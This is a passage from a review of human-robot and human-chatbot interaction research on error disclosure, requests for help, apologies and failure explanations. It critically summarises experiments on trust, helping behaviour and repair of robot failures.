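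The robot reported a problem four times during the game. Twice its camera had supposedly disconnected, and twice it did not know which square to choose. It then told half the children that it would take a guess and asked the other half, "Can you help me?" The researchers also varied the robot's expression. The neutral robot stated the problem flatly, while the emotional one added that it felt scared or stressed and changed its eyes and voice to match.

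All the children therefore heard an error explanation, but only half heard a request. After the game, an experimenter asked all the children how much they trusted the robot and how close they felt to it, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

| Robot's response to a problem | Closeness, neutral robot | Closeness, emotional robot | Trust, both robots together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it and guessed | 2.40 | 2.06 | 2.43 |
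| Disclosed it and asked for help | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.72 |

Children trusted the robot more when it asked for help (p = 0.010), whether or not it expressed emotion. When the emotional robot asked for help, they also felt closer to it (p = 0.011) and were more eager to play with it again. Asking made no detectable difference to how close they felt to the neutral robot. Flanagan and colleagues compare the robot that expressed fear but did not ask for help to a person who complains constantly and never seeks support.

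These differences are modest and measured on a short scale. Several other measures showed no difference, including how supportive the children thought the robot was and whether they minded the university replacing it.

The experiment provides less evidence about helping. The researchers recorded help during the game only when the robot had asked for it, not when it just disclosed its problem, so the experiment can't show whether asking brought more help than the explanation alone. All the children who played with the neutral asker suggested a move at least once, as did 92% of those with the emotional asker. Comforting remarks such as "take a deep breath" came from 24% of children with the neutral asker and 48% of those with the emotional one, but that difference was not statistically significant.

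In a final test of helping, the robot told every child that it was going to sleep and asked them to fetch its charging pad from another table. Neither the earlier requests nor the emotion affected whether children fetched it. Older children were more likely to fetch it, perhaps because they could read the label on the pad.

A neutral request was enough to raise trust, so a designer who wants only trust does not need to make a robot claim to be frightened. The emotional robot may also have misled children less than Li and colleagues' chatbot misled adults. Most children said it had been emotional during the game, but they did not think it was more capable of feeling than the neutral robot. Flanagan and colleagues suggest this is because it showed emotion only when something went wrong.

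### Precise requests

The children knew what to do when the robot asked for help partly because it had told them during a practice session. Someone who comes across a robot in difficulty hasn't had that practice, so the request itself must explain what to do. Knepper, Tellex and colleagues (2015) worked on this problem in *Recovering from failure by asking for help*, using robots that assembled IKEA furniture. When a robot detected that a step had failed, for example because a table leg was out of reach, it composed a spoken request for the action that would let it continue.

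The difficulty is that the shortest sentence that fits the situation may also fit others. "Give me the white leg" describes the wanted leg correctly, but is of little use if there are several white legs in the room. The researchers therefore had the robot estimate how a listener would understand each candidate sentence:

score = (weight of the interpretations that lead to the wanted action) ÷ (weight of all the interpretations)

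If two white legs fit "the white leg" equally well, the sentence scores one half. Adding "that is on the black table" rules out one of them and brings the score close to 1, so the robot chooses the longer sentence.

The team first tested the requests online. People saw a picture of a scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. "Help me" led to the right choice 21% of the time, fixed phrases such as "Please hand me part 2" 47%, and the requests that took the listener into account 64%. Requests written by people led to the right choice 94% of the time.

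The team then had 16 people build their own furniture near the robots and help when a robot asked. Half of them heard only "Please help me", and half heard the precise requests. People helped without error 78% of the time after a precise request and 57% of the time after a vague one (p = 0.039). Excluding requests to hand over a part, they also took less time after a precise request, 25 seconds instead of 33 (p = 0.092). Their help succeeded within a minute 80% of the time after a precise request and 70% after a vague one. With so few people, the differences in speed and in success within a minute could be due to chance. People who heard a vague request could try one thing after another until something worked.

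One participant who had heard only the vague request complained of not knowing which robot had the problem. The precise request, "Please give me the white table leg that is on the black table", fixed this without explaining why the robot couldn't get the leg itself. For a simple task, asking for the remedy is enough. Explaining the cause is more useful when the robot has chosen the wrong remedy, because a person who knows what went wrong can think of a better one. A shelf-filling robot in a later experiment gave both the cause and a remedy.

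### What signals and requests cost

Each precise request still took somebody away from their own work for about 25 seconds. Honig and Oron-Gilad list further drawbacks of the ways robots signal trouble. A light or icon on a robot's body reaches only people who are looking at it. A phone app works from anywhere, but it draws the user's eyes away from the robot and the task, which can be dangerous. People stop paying attention to a warning they see for a long time, and may give up on one that contains too much information. They could therefore start ignoring a robot's frequent calls for help, or give up on its full explanations.

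Speech can also raise expectations that the robot then fails to meet. In one experiment that Honig and Oron-Gilad review, people judged a robot that spoke conversationally more capable than one that spoke only as much as its job required, but after an error they judged the conversational robot less capable. A robot that announces its problem to the whole room may also embarrass its user. Their example is a robot that says it can't follow someone because the person's legs are wider or narrower than expected.

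## Apologies and explanations for chatbot and robot errors

A chatbot that gives a wrong answer usually doesn't need physical help, unlike a robot that can ask for a table leg it cannot reach. The chatbot typically responds to complaints by apologising. Researchers have mostly treated these apologies as a way to regain trust, so their experiments measure what people think of the agent afterwards more often than what people do to help it.

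In *AI Apology*, a review of this research, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) distinguish an apology's effects on feelings, social standing and knowledge. An apology can comfort the person who suffered the error, show that the offender accepts the standard it broke, and tell the person what happened and what to expect next. Experimenters can compare the results when an agent expresses only regret, states only the cause, or does both.

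### Three apologies from a chatbot

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people on Prolific three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. In the first, Alice says she likes problem-solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and Alice asks whether a boy would have received the same advice. In the second, the chatbot recommends a research article that does not exist, an error researchers call a hallucination or fabrication. In the third, it gives the wrong time for a reservation because it confused two time zones.

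The chatbot then apologised in one of three ways. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory apology also gave the cause of the error, such as the time zone difference. The empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm, such as the confusion and inconvenience of a wrong booking. The chatbot always ended with the same correction, and Alice always accepted it.

Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the one they preferred. With three pairs for each of three errors, each person made nine choices. The researchers turned these into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each apology a strength so that

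chance that people prefer A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Overall, people liked explanatory apologies best, empathic ones second best and rote ones least, but the order depended on the error. The researchers counted a preference as reliable only if its p-value was below 0.017, the Bonferroni threshold for three comparisons.

| Error | Explanatory or empathic? | Explanatory or rote? | Empathic or rote? |
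|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory (p < 0.001) | Explanatory (p < 0.001) | Empathic (p = 0.005) |
| Biased career advice | Empathic (p = 0.001) | No reliable preference (p = 0.333) | Empathic (p < 0.001) |
| Invented article | No reliable preference (p = 0.205) | No reliable preference (p = 0.040) | No reliable preference (p = 0.434) |

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. Those who rejected one most often complained about unnecessary information (19%) or about excuses and shifted blame (12%). The complaint about excuses fits the career advice best, because the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data. Some participants thought the chatbot was blaming something else for its sexism. Others didn't think the advice was much of an error.

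Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people had no clear preference about the invented article because nothing in ordinary life resembles it. People caught inventing a source seldom apologise cheerfully and offer another. The wording of the explanations may also have mattered. For the reservation, the chatbot named a specific mistake, which Alice could help prevent in future by stating her time zone. For the article, it explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. It then recommended another article, which anyone who believed the explanation had good reason to doubt too.

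Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), who also co-wrote this study, argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots cannot offer more than rote apologies, whatever their output looks like. The experiment treats a chatbot's message as an apology if the same words would count as one from a sincere person, so it does not depend on whether that argument is correct.

Participants also rated their reactions to each mistake from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged two of these ratings, how angry the mistake would make people and whether they would refuse to use the chatbot again. The averages were 3.69 for the invented article, 3.43 for the reservation and 3.27 for the biased advice, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.083). Averaging may have hidden differences between the two reactions, since one participant would not have been angry about the invented article but would probably have stopped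 using the chatbot.

In a third question, the researchers asked whether people would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time. People were more willing to trust it after the wrong reservation than after the biased advice (p < 0.05) or the invented article (p = 0.0016). The paper labels this question "future use intention" and concludes that inventing sources is the error most likely to drive users away. That conclusion goes too far, because the question was about trust, and the researchers did not separately compare the answers about not using the chatbot again. All three questions were also about the mistake, not the apology, so they cannot show whether a better apology would have kept any users.

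### A coach whose users wanted fewer words

*Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2024) reports a very different result with a robot that made mistakes repeatedly. The 90-centimetre robot led 12 employees through a short well-being exercise at their workplace each week for four weeks. In one exercise, they described things they were grateful for.

The researchers programmed the robot to make two mistakes per session, either interrupting the person or staying silent for 12 to 18 seconds. It then apologised, gave a technical reason such as a faulty microphone, said it was trying to do better and asked the person to repeat what they had been saying. With half of the employees, it also asked how the mistake had made them feel and responded to the answer.

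Trust in the robot declined over the four weeks in both groups. One user said that the explanations had come to feel like "excuses", and the robot's mistakes were in fact scheduled in advance. Users whom the robot asked about their feelings reported less irritation at the end than the other group (3.2 against 4.2 out of 5), but with only six people in each group, this is weak evidence of an effect. Every user experienced both the mistakes and the apologies, so the study can't show which of them reduced trust.

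Ten of the users later took part in a workshop, where they considered 12 situations in which the robot had gone wrong and chose how it should respond. They could choose several responses for each situation. Across all the situations, they chose a brief apology 48 times, no response 32 times, an empathic response 15 times, instructions for using the robot 10 times and a technical explanation 6 times. Brief apologies and silence together made up 72% of the choices.

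Some of the disagreement with Ashktorab and colleagues arises because their participants could not choose silence, as every version of the chatbot apologised. Some of those participants also valued brevity. Of those who chose the rote apology, 61% liked it for being short and direct.

The situations also differ. Alice's chatbot made one mistake per conversation, while the coach made eight over a month and repeated much the same apology. A reader can skim a written explanation in a second or two, but a spoken explanation of the robot's microphone delays a person who is talking about their life. The coach's users could also tell that it had interrupted them, while Alice suspected a time zone mix-up but could not be sure. Explanations seem to be more useful when the error is new and the person is unsure of its cause, and less useful when the person mainly wants to carry on.

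### Regret, explanation or both

Zhu and colleagues advise acknowledging a mistake as well as explaining it, reasoning that an explanation helps people understand a failure, an expression of regret repairs the relationship, and the two work best together. They draw this reasoning from an experiment by Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*.

The 66 participants, mostly students, played a game resembling a first-person shooter. Each tried to reach a base camp while an artificial teammate, controlled by a hidden operator, advised them when to take shelter. Its first warning was correct. It then said it detected no enemies and advised the player to move forward, but an enemy appeared, shouting, and the edges of the screen turned red.

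The teammate told all four groups, "The advice I gave you was wrong." The first group heard nothing more. The second also heard that the teammate had made a wrong classification because the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon. The third also heard "I am really sorry", and the fourth heard both the explanation and the apology.

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the ambush and rose to 4.44 after the message. The increase was statistically significant only in the group that heard both the explanation and the regret (p < 0.001). It fell just short of significance with regret alone (p = 0.056) and was not significant with the explanation alone (p = 0.142) or the bare admission (p = 0.199).

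This supports the recommendation less firmly than it may seem. The group that would hear both messages had already lost more trust during the ambush than the groups that heard only one, although the game had been identical for everyone up to then. It had the most trust to regain, and unusually low averages tend to rise when measured again. At the end, the group that had heard only the bare admission still trusted the agent more than the group that had heard both messages. With 14 to 18 people per group, chance differences like this are common.

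The researchers also did not measure understanding, so the idea that explanation and regret play different roles is an interpretation. In the debriefing, some participants said the explanation had reassured them, while others became suspicious because it showed how close the agent was to the limits of its abilities.

A later experiment with 44 people suggests that the content of an explanation matters as much as whether one is given. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), each participant went on two missions, and on each one a human or robotic partner led them into an explosive. On one mission the partner blamed a weak sensor. On the other the partner admitted deliberately choosing the quickest route despite knowing the danger.

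After the sensor explanation, ratings of the partner's ability, goodwill and honesty all recovered. After the partner admitted to a choice, its ability rating improved but its goodwill rating fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7 out of 5. The pattern was the same for human and robotic partners. The sensor explanation restored these ratings without the word "sorry", although it did admit the failure and the danger to the participant. These results give anyone whose main goal is to gain trust a reason to describe every harmful choice as a malfunction.

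### Errors by people and errors by machines

*Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) tested how 250 people reacted to errors, varying whether a human or an AI had made the error and how serious it was. Human errors drew stronger negative emotions at both levels of seriousness, which suggests that people don't judge machines by the standards they use for one another. The gap was smaller among people who credited AI with more "experience", which in research on how people perceive minds usually means the capacity to feel.

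Even when an AI's error provokes less anger, it can damage trust more widely. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in which an AI's error led people to doubt other AI systems more than a comparable human error led them to doubt other people. This seems to happen because people believe AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. A chatbot that invents an article, for example, may lead people to doubt chatbots in general.

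*Anger Against the Algorithm?*, an experiment with 210 people, found that a generative AI that seemed more human also seemed more reliable, and its errors caused less anger and frustration. Qin and colleagues' result might have led us to expect more anger. Perhaps people get angrier with a human because they hold a human responsible, while a human manner makes a machine more pleasant without making it seem responsible for its errors.

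Pleasantness has limited benefits, though. In *Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted by reaction* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023), 197 people in Japan entered their weekly schedules with a cartoon-like robotic agent. The agent responded to some participants' entries with gestures and comments, and stood still for others. Some participants also chose its colour. At the end, the agent displayed the schedule with waking and sleeping times swapped and several days mixed up.

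Participants rated their empathy with the agent before and after the task, on 12 questions scored from 12 to 60 in total. The average fell from 37.81 to 34.83, and neither the agent's reactions nor the choice of colour reliably affected the fall. Every agent made mistakes, so the tedium of entering a schedule might explain some of the decline. Still, the decline complicates Li and colleagues' argument that empathy leads people to help. They did not measure empathy before their chatbot's errors, so they could not tell whether its apology increased empathy or only restored empathy lost because of the errors.

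### Trusting an agent and correcting it

An apology that restores trust in an agent can make people less likely to correct its errors, though these studies might suggest the opposite. People have to notice an error before they can correct it, and those who trust an agent have less reason to check its work. If an expression of regret raises trust in an agent that is no more reliable than before, people may miss its next mistake. But correction also takes effort, and someone who has given up on an agent won't make that effort. Alice might distrust the chatbot just enough to check its next reservation, or so much that she makes the reservation herself. People with moderate trust may correct agents the most, though that is a guess.

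Some evidence suggests that an agent's behavior can affect people's trust or forgiveness without affecting their willingness to follow its advice, use it again or help it. In the 2021 experiment by Kox and colleagues, none of the messages, including the combination that raised trust, made people reliably more willing to follow the agent's next piece of advice. However, people who trusted the agent more at the start were also more willing to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.51). Among Tsumura and Yamada's participants, ratings of whether they could forgive the agent varied somewhat with its reactions, but willingness to use it again did not. The children who played with the robot Misty trusted it more when it asked for help, but were no more likely to fetch its charging pad.

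Axelsson and colleagues provide the best hint that people may help an agent they trust less. Their users' trust fell over a month, but in the workshop the users still wanted instructions for cases "when the user can actually make a simple fix", such as moving the microphone closer. However, this was only what they said they wanted, and they wanted the agent to stay silent far more often. Similarly, in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, 15% of participants' comments on the invented article mentioned changing how they would use the chatbot. Some participants may have meant checking its references, and others not asking for any.

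Other evidence suggests that people may give up on helping. In the same set of comments, 18% expressed a loss of trust in the system. People who believe that AI cannot learn from errors would probably also see correction as pointless, except to complete the current task. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Foosherian and colleagues on chatbots that misunderstand a user's phrasing. Users most liked sharing the work of adapting with the chatbot and least liked doing it all themselves. Willingness to help may therefore depend less on trust than on whether the agent appears to share the work.

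None of these experiments measured correction directly. Participants only read about Alice, whose chatbot fixed its own mistakes once she pointed them out. Tsumura and Yamada analysed only people who had reported that the schedule was wrong, and none of them had the chance to fix it. The coach asked people to repeat themselves, but the researchers relied on questionnaires and interviews and did not compare how readily people repeated themselves as their trust declined. A direct test would have the agent apologise, let it make further mistakes, and count how many of them people notice and correct.

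## A household robot that said why it had stopped

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed people a robot that had stopped partway through a chore and asked them what had gone wrong and how to fix it. This came closer to measuring help than the experiments on apologies, which mostly measured trust.

The furniture-building robots in the experiment by Knepper and colleagues worked out what help they needed and asked a person for it. Das and colleagues did not assume that a robot can identify its own remedy. Their robot reported at most its last completed step, the action that had failed and the cause, and the person had to work out the fix. The intended helpers were people such as homeowners, laboratory technicians and warehouse workers, who are likely to be nearest when a robot fails and have no training in robotics.

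### The chore and its faults

The robot was a simulated Fetch, a wheeled machine with one arm, a gripper and a camera in its head. It had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The software divided this task into actions, including driving to the table, recognising the objects on it, planning a grip and lifting. Each action had a status of 1 if the robot had completed it, 0 if it was in progress and −1 if it had failed. When any action failed, the robot halted and could not continue without a person's help.

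A status of −1 shows which action failed but not why, so Das and colleagues drew up a fault tree, a diagram that branches from each type of failure to its possible causes. Recognition can fail because the object is missing or hidden. Planning the arm's movement can fail because the object is too far away or too close to other objects. Driving can fail because of an error in the robot's controller. The tree had six causes in all, each with one matching fix that a person could make but the robot could not. For instance, a person can move a bottle that hides the carton.

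Some of these faults are external, meaning that a person can see them in the scene, as Epi's opponents could see the balls it dropped. Others are internal faults in the robot's hardware or software that people can't see, such as a software error that stops the robot in the middle of the kitchen. One would therefore expect explanations to help more with internal faults.

### Five versions of the explanation

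Das and colleagues compared five conditions. These are the explanations for a hidden object, slightly shortened:

| Condition | Explanation |
|---|---|
| None | (nothing) |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and cause | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| Previous step and failed action | The robot scanned its location but could not find the object. |
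| Previous step, failed action and cause | The robot scanned its location but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

The paper calls an explanation "action-based" if it includes only the failed action and "context-based" if it adds the cause. Either kind can also include "history", the last step the robot completed.

"Could not find the object" fits both a hidden carton and a missing one, and a person needs the words "hidden from view" to know which it is. Knowing the previous step rules out earlier faults. If the robot has finished scanning the table, it must have reached the table, so the fault is not in its driving. But it would scan the table in the same way whether the carton was hidden or missing, so a person who knows only the previous step can't tell which it is.

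### Naming the cause and choosing the fix

The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first stage, assuming these were not novices. That left 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each condition.

Participants first watched three videos of the robot doing the chore successfully. They then saw six failures, one for each cause, without explanations. For each failure, they watched short animations of the robot's actions, looked at three views of the final scene, and chose a cause and a fix. They then did the same for 12 new failures, two for each cause, with whatever explanation their condition provided. Because they saw their scores as they went along, they could improve through practice alone, and the group without explanations shows by how much.

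The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a person's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the person found. Each participant's result was their F1 score in the second stage minus their score in the first, calculated separately for causes and fixes.

The table gives the p-values for the overall effects. The first two rows pool all the faults, and the last two compare all five conditions on one kind of fault.

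| Comparison | Naming the cause | Choosing the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cause stated, not stated, or no explanation | 0.0018 | Misprinted |
| Previous step stated, not stated, or no explanation | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| All five conditions, external faults | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| All five conditions, internal faults | 0.003 | 0.061 |

People who read an explanation that stated the cause improved more at naming it than people who read no explanation (p = 0.0012) or one that described only actions (p = 0.014). This is unsurprising, since the explanation more or less contained the answer, but it shows that people understood and believed the explanation.

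The misprint makes the evidence on fixes harder to interpret. The paper calls the overall effect of giving the cause "trending", a word it otherwise uses for p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, but gives the figure as "t=0.0016". If that is a p-value, the effect was highly significant and "trending" is the wrong word. In the clearer direct comparison, people who read the cause chose fixes better than people who got no explanation (p = 0.007). However, the paper reports no such advantage over people who read only about the robot's actions, so the cause may not be what improved their choices.

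These effects were large. By a rough calculation from the test statistics and group sizes, people who read the cause did better than people who read nothing by about 1.2 standard deviations at naming the cause and 1.0 at choosing the fix. Emotional language from Li and colleagues' chatbot raised people's stated willingness to help by only a third of a standard deviation. Small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect, and the measures are very different, but it seems easier to give people the knowledge to help than to make them more willing.

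The evidence for including history is weaker. History had a significant overall effect on naming the cause but not on choosing the fix. People who read the previous step did better on both measures than people who read nothing (p = 0.003 and p = 0.006), but all of them had also read about the failed action, and half had read the cause. Isolating the value of history requires comparing them with people who had the same information without the previous step, and the paper reports no significant advantage over that group.

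When the fault was internal, people were better at naming the cause (p = 0.0018) and choosing the fix (p = 0.044) with the fullest explanation than with none. When it was external, the fullest explanation again helped them name the cause (p = 0.027), but no version reliably improved their choice of fix. This fits the expectation that people need explanations more when they can't see the problem. However, the researchers did not test whether the benefit differed between the two kinds of fault, and a smaller p-value for one kind does not establish that it did.

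### Turning the robot's state into a sentence

The explanations in the first study were scripted. Das and colleagues then built a program that used the robot's own data to produce the fullest version, which gave the previous step, the failed action and the cause. They adapted software that had described in words the moves of an agent playing the arcade game Frogger, treating the problem as a kind of translation.

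The program is a neural network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder condenses the names of the objects near the robot into 20 numbers. The program combines these with measurements such as the robot's speed, its distance from the wanted object, the distances between that object and its neighbours, whether the object is present, and the status of every action. The decoder then writes the sentence one word at a time, choosing the most probable next word given the data and the words so far, until it produces a stop signal. If recognition has failed and the carton is not among the nearby objects, for example, the network should learn to write that the carton is not present.

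The researchers trained the network on 60 simulated failures in the kitchen. They labelled each moment of failure with the scripted explanation and each normal moment with a plain description such as "robot moving to dining table". They trained ten versions of the network and tested them on 12 failures in a simulated office, which had different objects and places. On average, the versions produced the right explanation, word for word, 81.81% of the time.

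That is a strict way to mark the sentences, but the task was fairly easy because the office objects corresponded one to one with the kitchen objects, and the chore and the six causes were the same. In effect, the program had to pick the right sentence from six familiar ones.

It also gave a wrong explanation almost one time in five. The program often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, so a helper who believed it might clear a space around a carton that the robot still couldn't reach.

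### Comparing the program with the script

For the second study, the researchers recruited 45 people and kept 41, again excluding those with perfect scores in the first stage. Participants saw kitchen failures without explanations, then office failures with generated explanations, scripted explanations or none. Each group had 12 to 15 people.

People were better at naming the cause with generated explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.0005). They were also better at choosing the fix, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.060), while the advantage of scripted explanations over no explanation was just significant (p = 0.038). Generated and scripted explanations did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.97 for both), and the researchers concluded that the generated ones were just as effective.

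The study was too small to support that conclusion. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. With about 14 people per group, the uncertainty in each comparison is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation in either direction. The advantage of scripted explanations over none, for choosing the fix, was only about one standard deviation. The generated explanations could therefore have been much worse than the scripted ones without the study detecting it. To show that two kinds of explanation are equivalent, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

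The choice of program also favoured the generated explanations. The researchers picked whichever of the ten versions did best on the office failures, then tested people on office failures. Participants probably read fewer wrong explanations than the average accuracy suggests, so the study gives little evidence of how people cope with them.

### More exact causes

Later in 2021, two members of the team tested more specific wording and harder failures in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021). They replaced phrases such as "hidden from view" with the object's exact position, saying, for example, that a credit card is underneath a newspaper. Their software extracted relations between objects from the robot's camera image. One kind of explanation listed every relation involving the wanted object, and another included only the relations ranked most likely to have caused the failure.

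The researchers tested these on 90 people, with 15 in each of six conditions. Some failures had more than one cause, so participants could now choose several causes and fixes. The earlier study had artificially given every fault a single right answer.

Overall, people understood the failure better with ranked explanations than with no explanation, the older cause sentences or the full list of relations (p < 0.001 for each). The full list was accurate in principle, but irrelevant details obscured the cause. When a failure had several causes, though, only ranked explanations that the researchers had prepared from correct data helped people identify them, and those generated by the software did not.

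The older sentences made people worse at understanding some failures. The program that generated them could express only a few causes, and an object being too fragile to pick up was not one of them, so when that was the cause, the explanation had to be false.

### Language models as the robot's writer

The 2021 program predates the spread of large language models and is very small by 2026 standards. A language model can describe faults that nobody listed, but its descriptions can be wrong. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a language model with access to an assistive robot's internal data correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was right in about 79% of its explanations of errors in the robot's record of its surroundings and 78% of its suggestions for recovery. The tests did not involve human helpers.

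Making an error explanation clearer may not improve the help people give. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers found Python's standard error messages easier to read after a language model had rewritten them, but they did not reliably fix more errors with the rewritten messages.

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what helpers accomplished. The messages were requests for help, not explanations of a fault. Three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) each wrote one request for each of eight situations in a browser game. Seventy people then tried to carry out the requests by driving a robot, connecting its parts or fetching an object. Half of them could see reference information, such as the names of parts and rooms.

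Helpers with this information succeeded in 73.9% of attempts, and helpers without it in 57.5%. In an earlier round, when people wrote the requests, helpers without the information succeeded in 47.9% of attempts. But that figure was 60.1% for the requests that both kinds of helper attempted, so it is not clear that the models wrote better requests than people did.

The content of a request seems to have mattered more than who wrote it. In the repair task, the parts had invented technical names such as "Vornak". When people's requests gave only these names, 88.9% of helpers who could see the labels succeeded, against 7.3% of those who could not. When requests described how the parts looked instead, the rates were 85.7% and 68.8%. Ekpo and colleagues did not assign the wording at random, so some of the difference may come from better writers choosing to describe the parts. Still, a technical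 name is little help to someone who doesn't know what it refers to, and an explanation that blames a "controller error" could leave a homeowner just as lost, even if it is true.

An agent may also use an explanation to repair its own failure. *LEAF* (2026) gave AI agents that controlled robots one more try at tasks they had failed. When told the physical cause of the failure, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93.3% of retries and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 61.1%. When the researchers also supplied a repair that had worked in simulation, the rates fell to 83.3% and 58.3%, apparently because the agents followed the instructions too rigidly. GPT-6 Astra, which gripped objects less precisely, improved from 71.4% to 85.7% with the added repair. If agents can act on a correct diagnosis, people may need to help mainly when the diagnosis is wrong or the robot physically cannot make the repair.

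### From choosing a fix to making one

Participants in both 2021 papers chose a fix on a screen and did not have to carry it out. In a real kitchen, a person who knows that the carton is too far away still has to judge where the robot can reach it, move it there and get the robot going again. They also have to be willing to get up and help, whereas the participants were paid for their answers.

Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, had ten people fix errors beside a real robot arm that sorted cubes. The arm stopped when a cube was the wrong one or was out of reach. It first reported only "Error occurred", and people had to type questions to learn more. When they asked why, one version of the dialogue gave a short answer with a remedy, and the other gave a fuller answer that also described the problem precisely. Five of the ten participants resolved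 the error with the shorter answers, and eight did with the fuller ones. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. Some people still could not make the repair when they had an explanation available. A later experiment tested similar explanations with more people and a physical shelf-filling robot that failed repeatedly.

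## A shelf-filling robot that failed over four rounds

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues had people fix a robot's failures themselves instead of picking a fix from a list. The 55 participants had never worked physically with a robot. Each worked with a Baxter, an industrial robot, to put 16 household objects on a shelf over four rounds of four. The researchers programmed the robot to fail on nine of the objects and recorded whether the person fixed each failure.

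### Three failures and their repairs

In each round, participants put the objects on marked spots on a table. The robot then had to detect each object, pick it up, carry it and place it on the shelf. The planned failures occurred during the last three steps.

In a pick failure, the object did not fit in the robot's gripper, and the person had to put it in. In a carry failure, the object was too heavy for the arm, so the robot held it out for the person to take and put on the shelf. In a place failure, the arm could not reach the right spot on the lower shelf, and the person had to take the object and put it there. The robot failed twice on two of the objects, for 11 failures in all. For example, a cloth bag in the first round did not fit in the gripper, and then was too heavy once the person had handed it over.

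The instructions did not mention failures. If the person did not resolve a failure, the robot repeated itself up to five times, three seconds apart. After that, an experimenter secretly moved the robot on to its next step.

### What the robot said

Each time it failed, the robot shook its head and acted out the problem, for example by stopping its arm near the lower shelf. It then usually spoke. The researchers wrote three levels of explanation, based on ones that Das and colleagues had tested with videos.

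When the robot failed to place an object, it said at the low level, "I can't place the object", followed by "Place it for me". At the medium level, it added the cause, "because the destination is out of my arm's reach", and turned the command into a question. At the high level, it also mentioned the last step that had worked and asked the person to put the object "on the shelf location that is out of my reach".

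The researchers assigned 11 people to each of five schedules. Three were fixed and kept the explanations at one level (low, medium or high) in every round. The other two reduced the explanations over time, on the idea that someone who has heard the full explanation once may need only a reminder. On the slow schedule, the explanations went from high to medium to low, and in the last round the robot only gestured. On the rapid schedule, they were high in the first round and low in the other three.

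### The first round

Three of the five schedules began with high explanations, so 33 people heard those in the first round, 11 heard medium ones and 11 heard low ones. The table shows how many people resolved each failure.

| Explanation | Pick | Carry | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Medium | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| High | 33 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 20 of 33 |

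Everyone resolved the pick failure. Khanna and colleagues point out that anyone can see a gripper failing to grasp an object, whatever the reason, and that the obvious response is to hand the object to the robot.

The place failure was much harder. The researchers think that people who got it wrong understood that the robot couldn't place the box, but put it on the upper shelf. Nothing about the box showed which shelf it belonged on, so people could see the failure without knowing how to fix it. Das and colleagues distinguished faults that people can see from faults they can't. The shelf experiment suggests a slightly different test, which is whether people can see the remedy.

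High explanations did better than low ones for place failures (p = 0.034), but the difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three pairwise comparisons between levels.

It is also unclear which part of the high explanation helped. Adding the cause raised successes only from two in 11 to three in 11. The large improvement came with the high level, which added both the last successful step and the location. The location in the request probably helped most, because hearing that the robot can carry a box doesn't tell anyone where the box goes. If so, people benefited more from a precise request, as with the furniture-building robots, than from an explanation of the error. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the robot made a request at every spoken level and the request became more specific as the explanation grew. A further group that heard only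 "Place it on the lower shelf for me" would have separated them.

### Why the medium explanation may have done worst

When the robot couldn't carry an object, people succeeded less often if it explained why than if it simply said it couldn't. The low explanation was "I can't carry the object" and "Carry it for me". The medium one added that the object was too heavy for the robot's arm and asked, "Can you carry the object for me?" Six of 11 people succeeded with the medium explanation, compared with nine of 11 with the low one.

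Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can hinder people when it doesn't point to a resolution. They link this to the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which says that people prefer simpler explanations with fewer causes. A person who hears that a bag is too heavy may now wonder whether to empty it or put it back on the table, but still doesn't know where to carry it. The high explanation gave the destination by asking the person to carry the object "and place it on the shelf", and 32 of 33 people did so.

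The order of events may have added to the confusion. The first carry failure involved the cloth bag, which the person had just handed to the robot because it asked. Seconds later, the robot said the bag was too heavy and offered it back.

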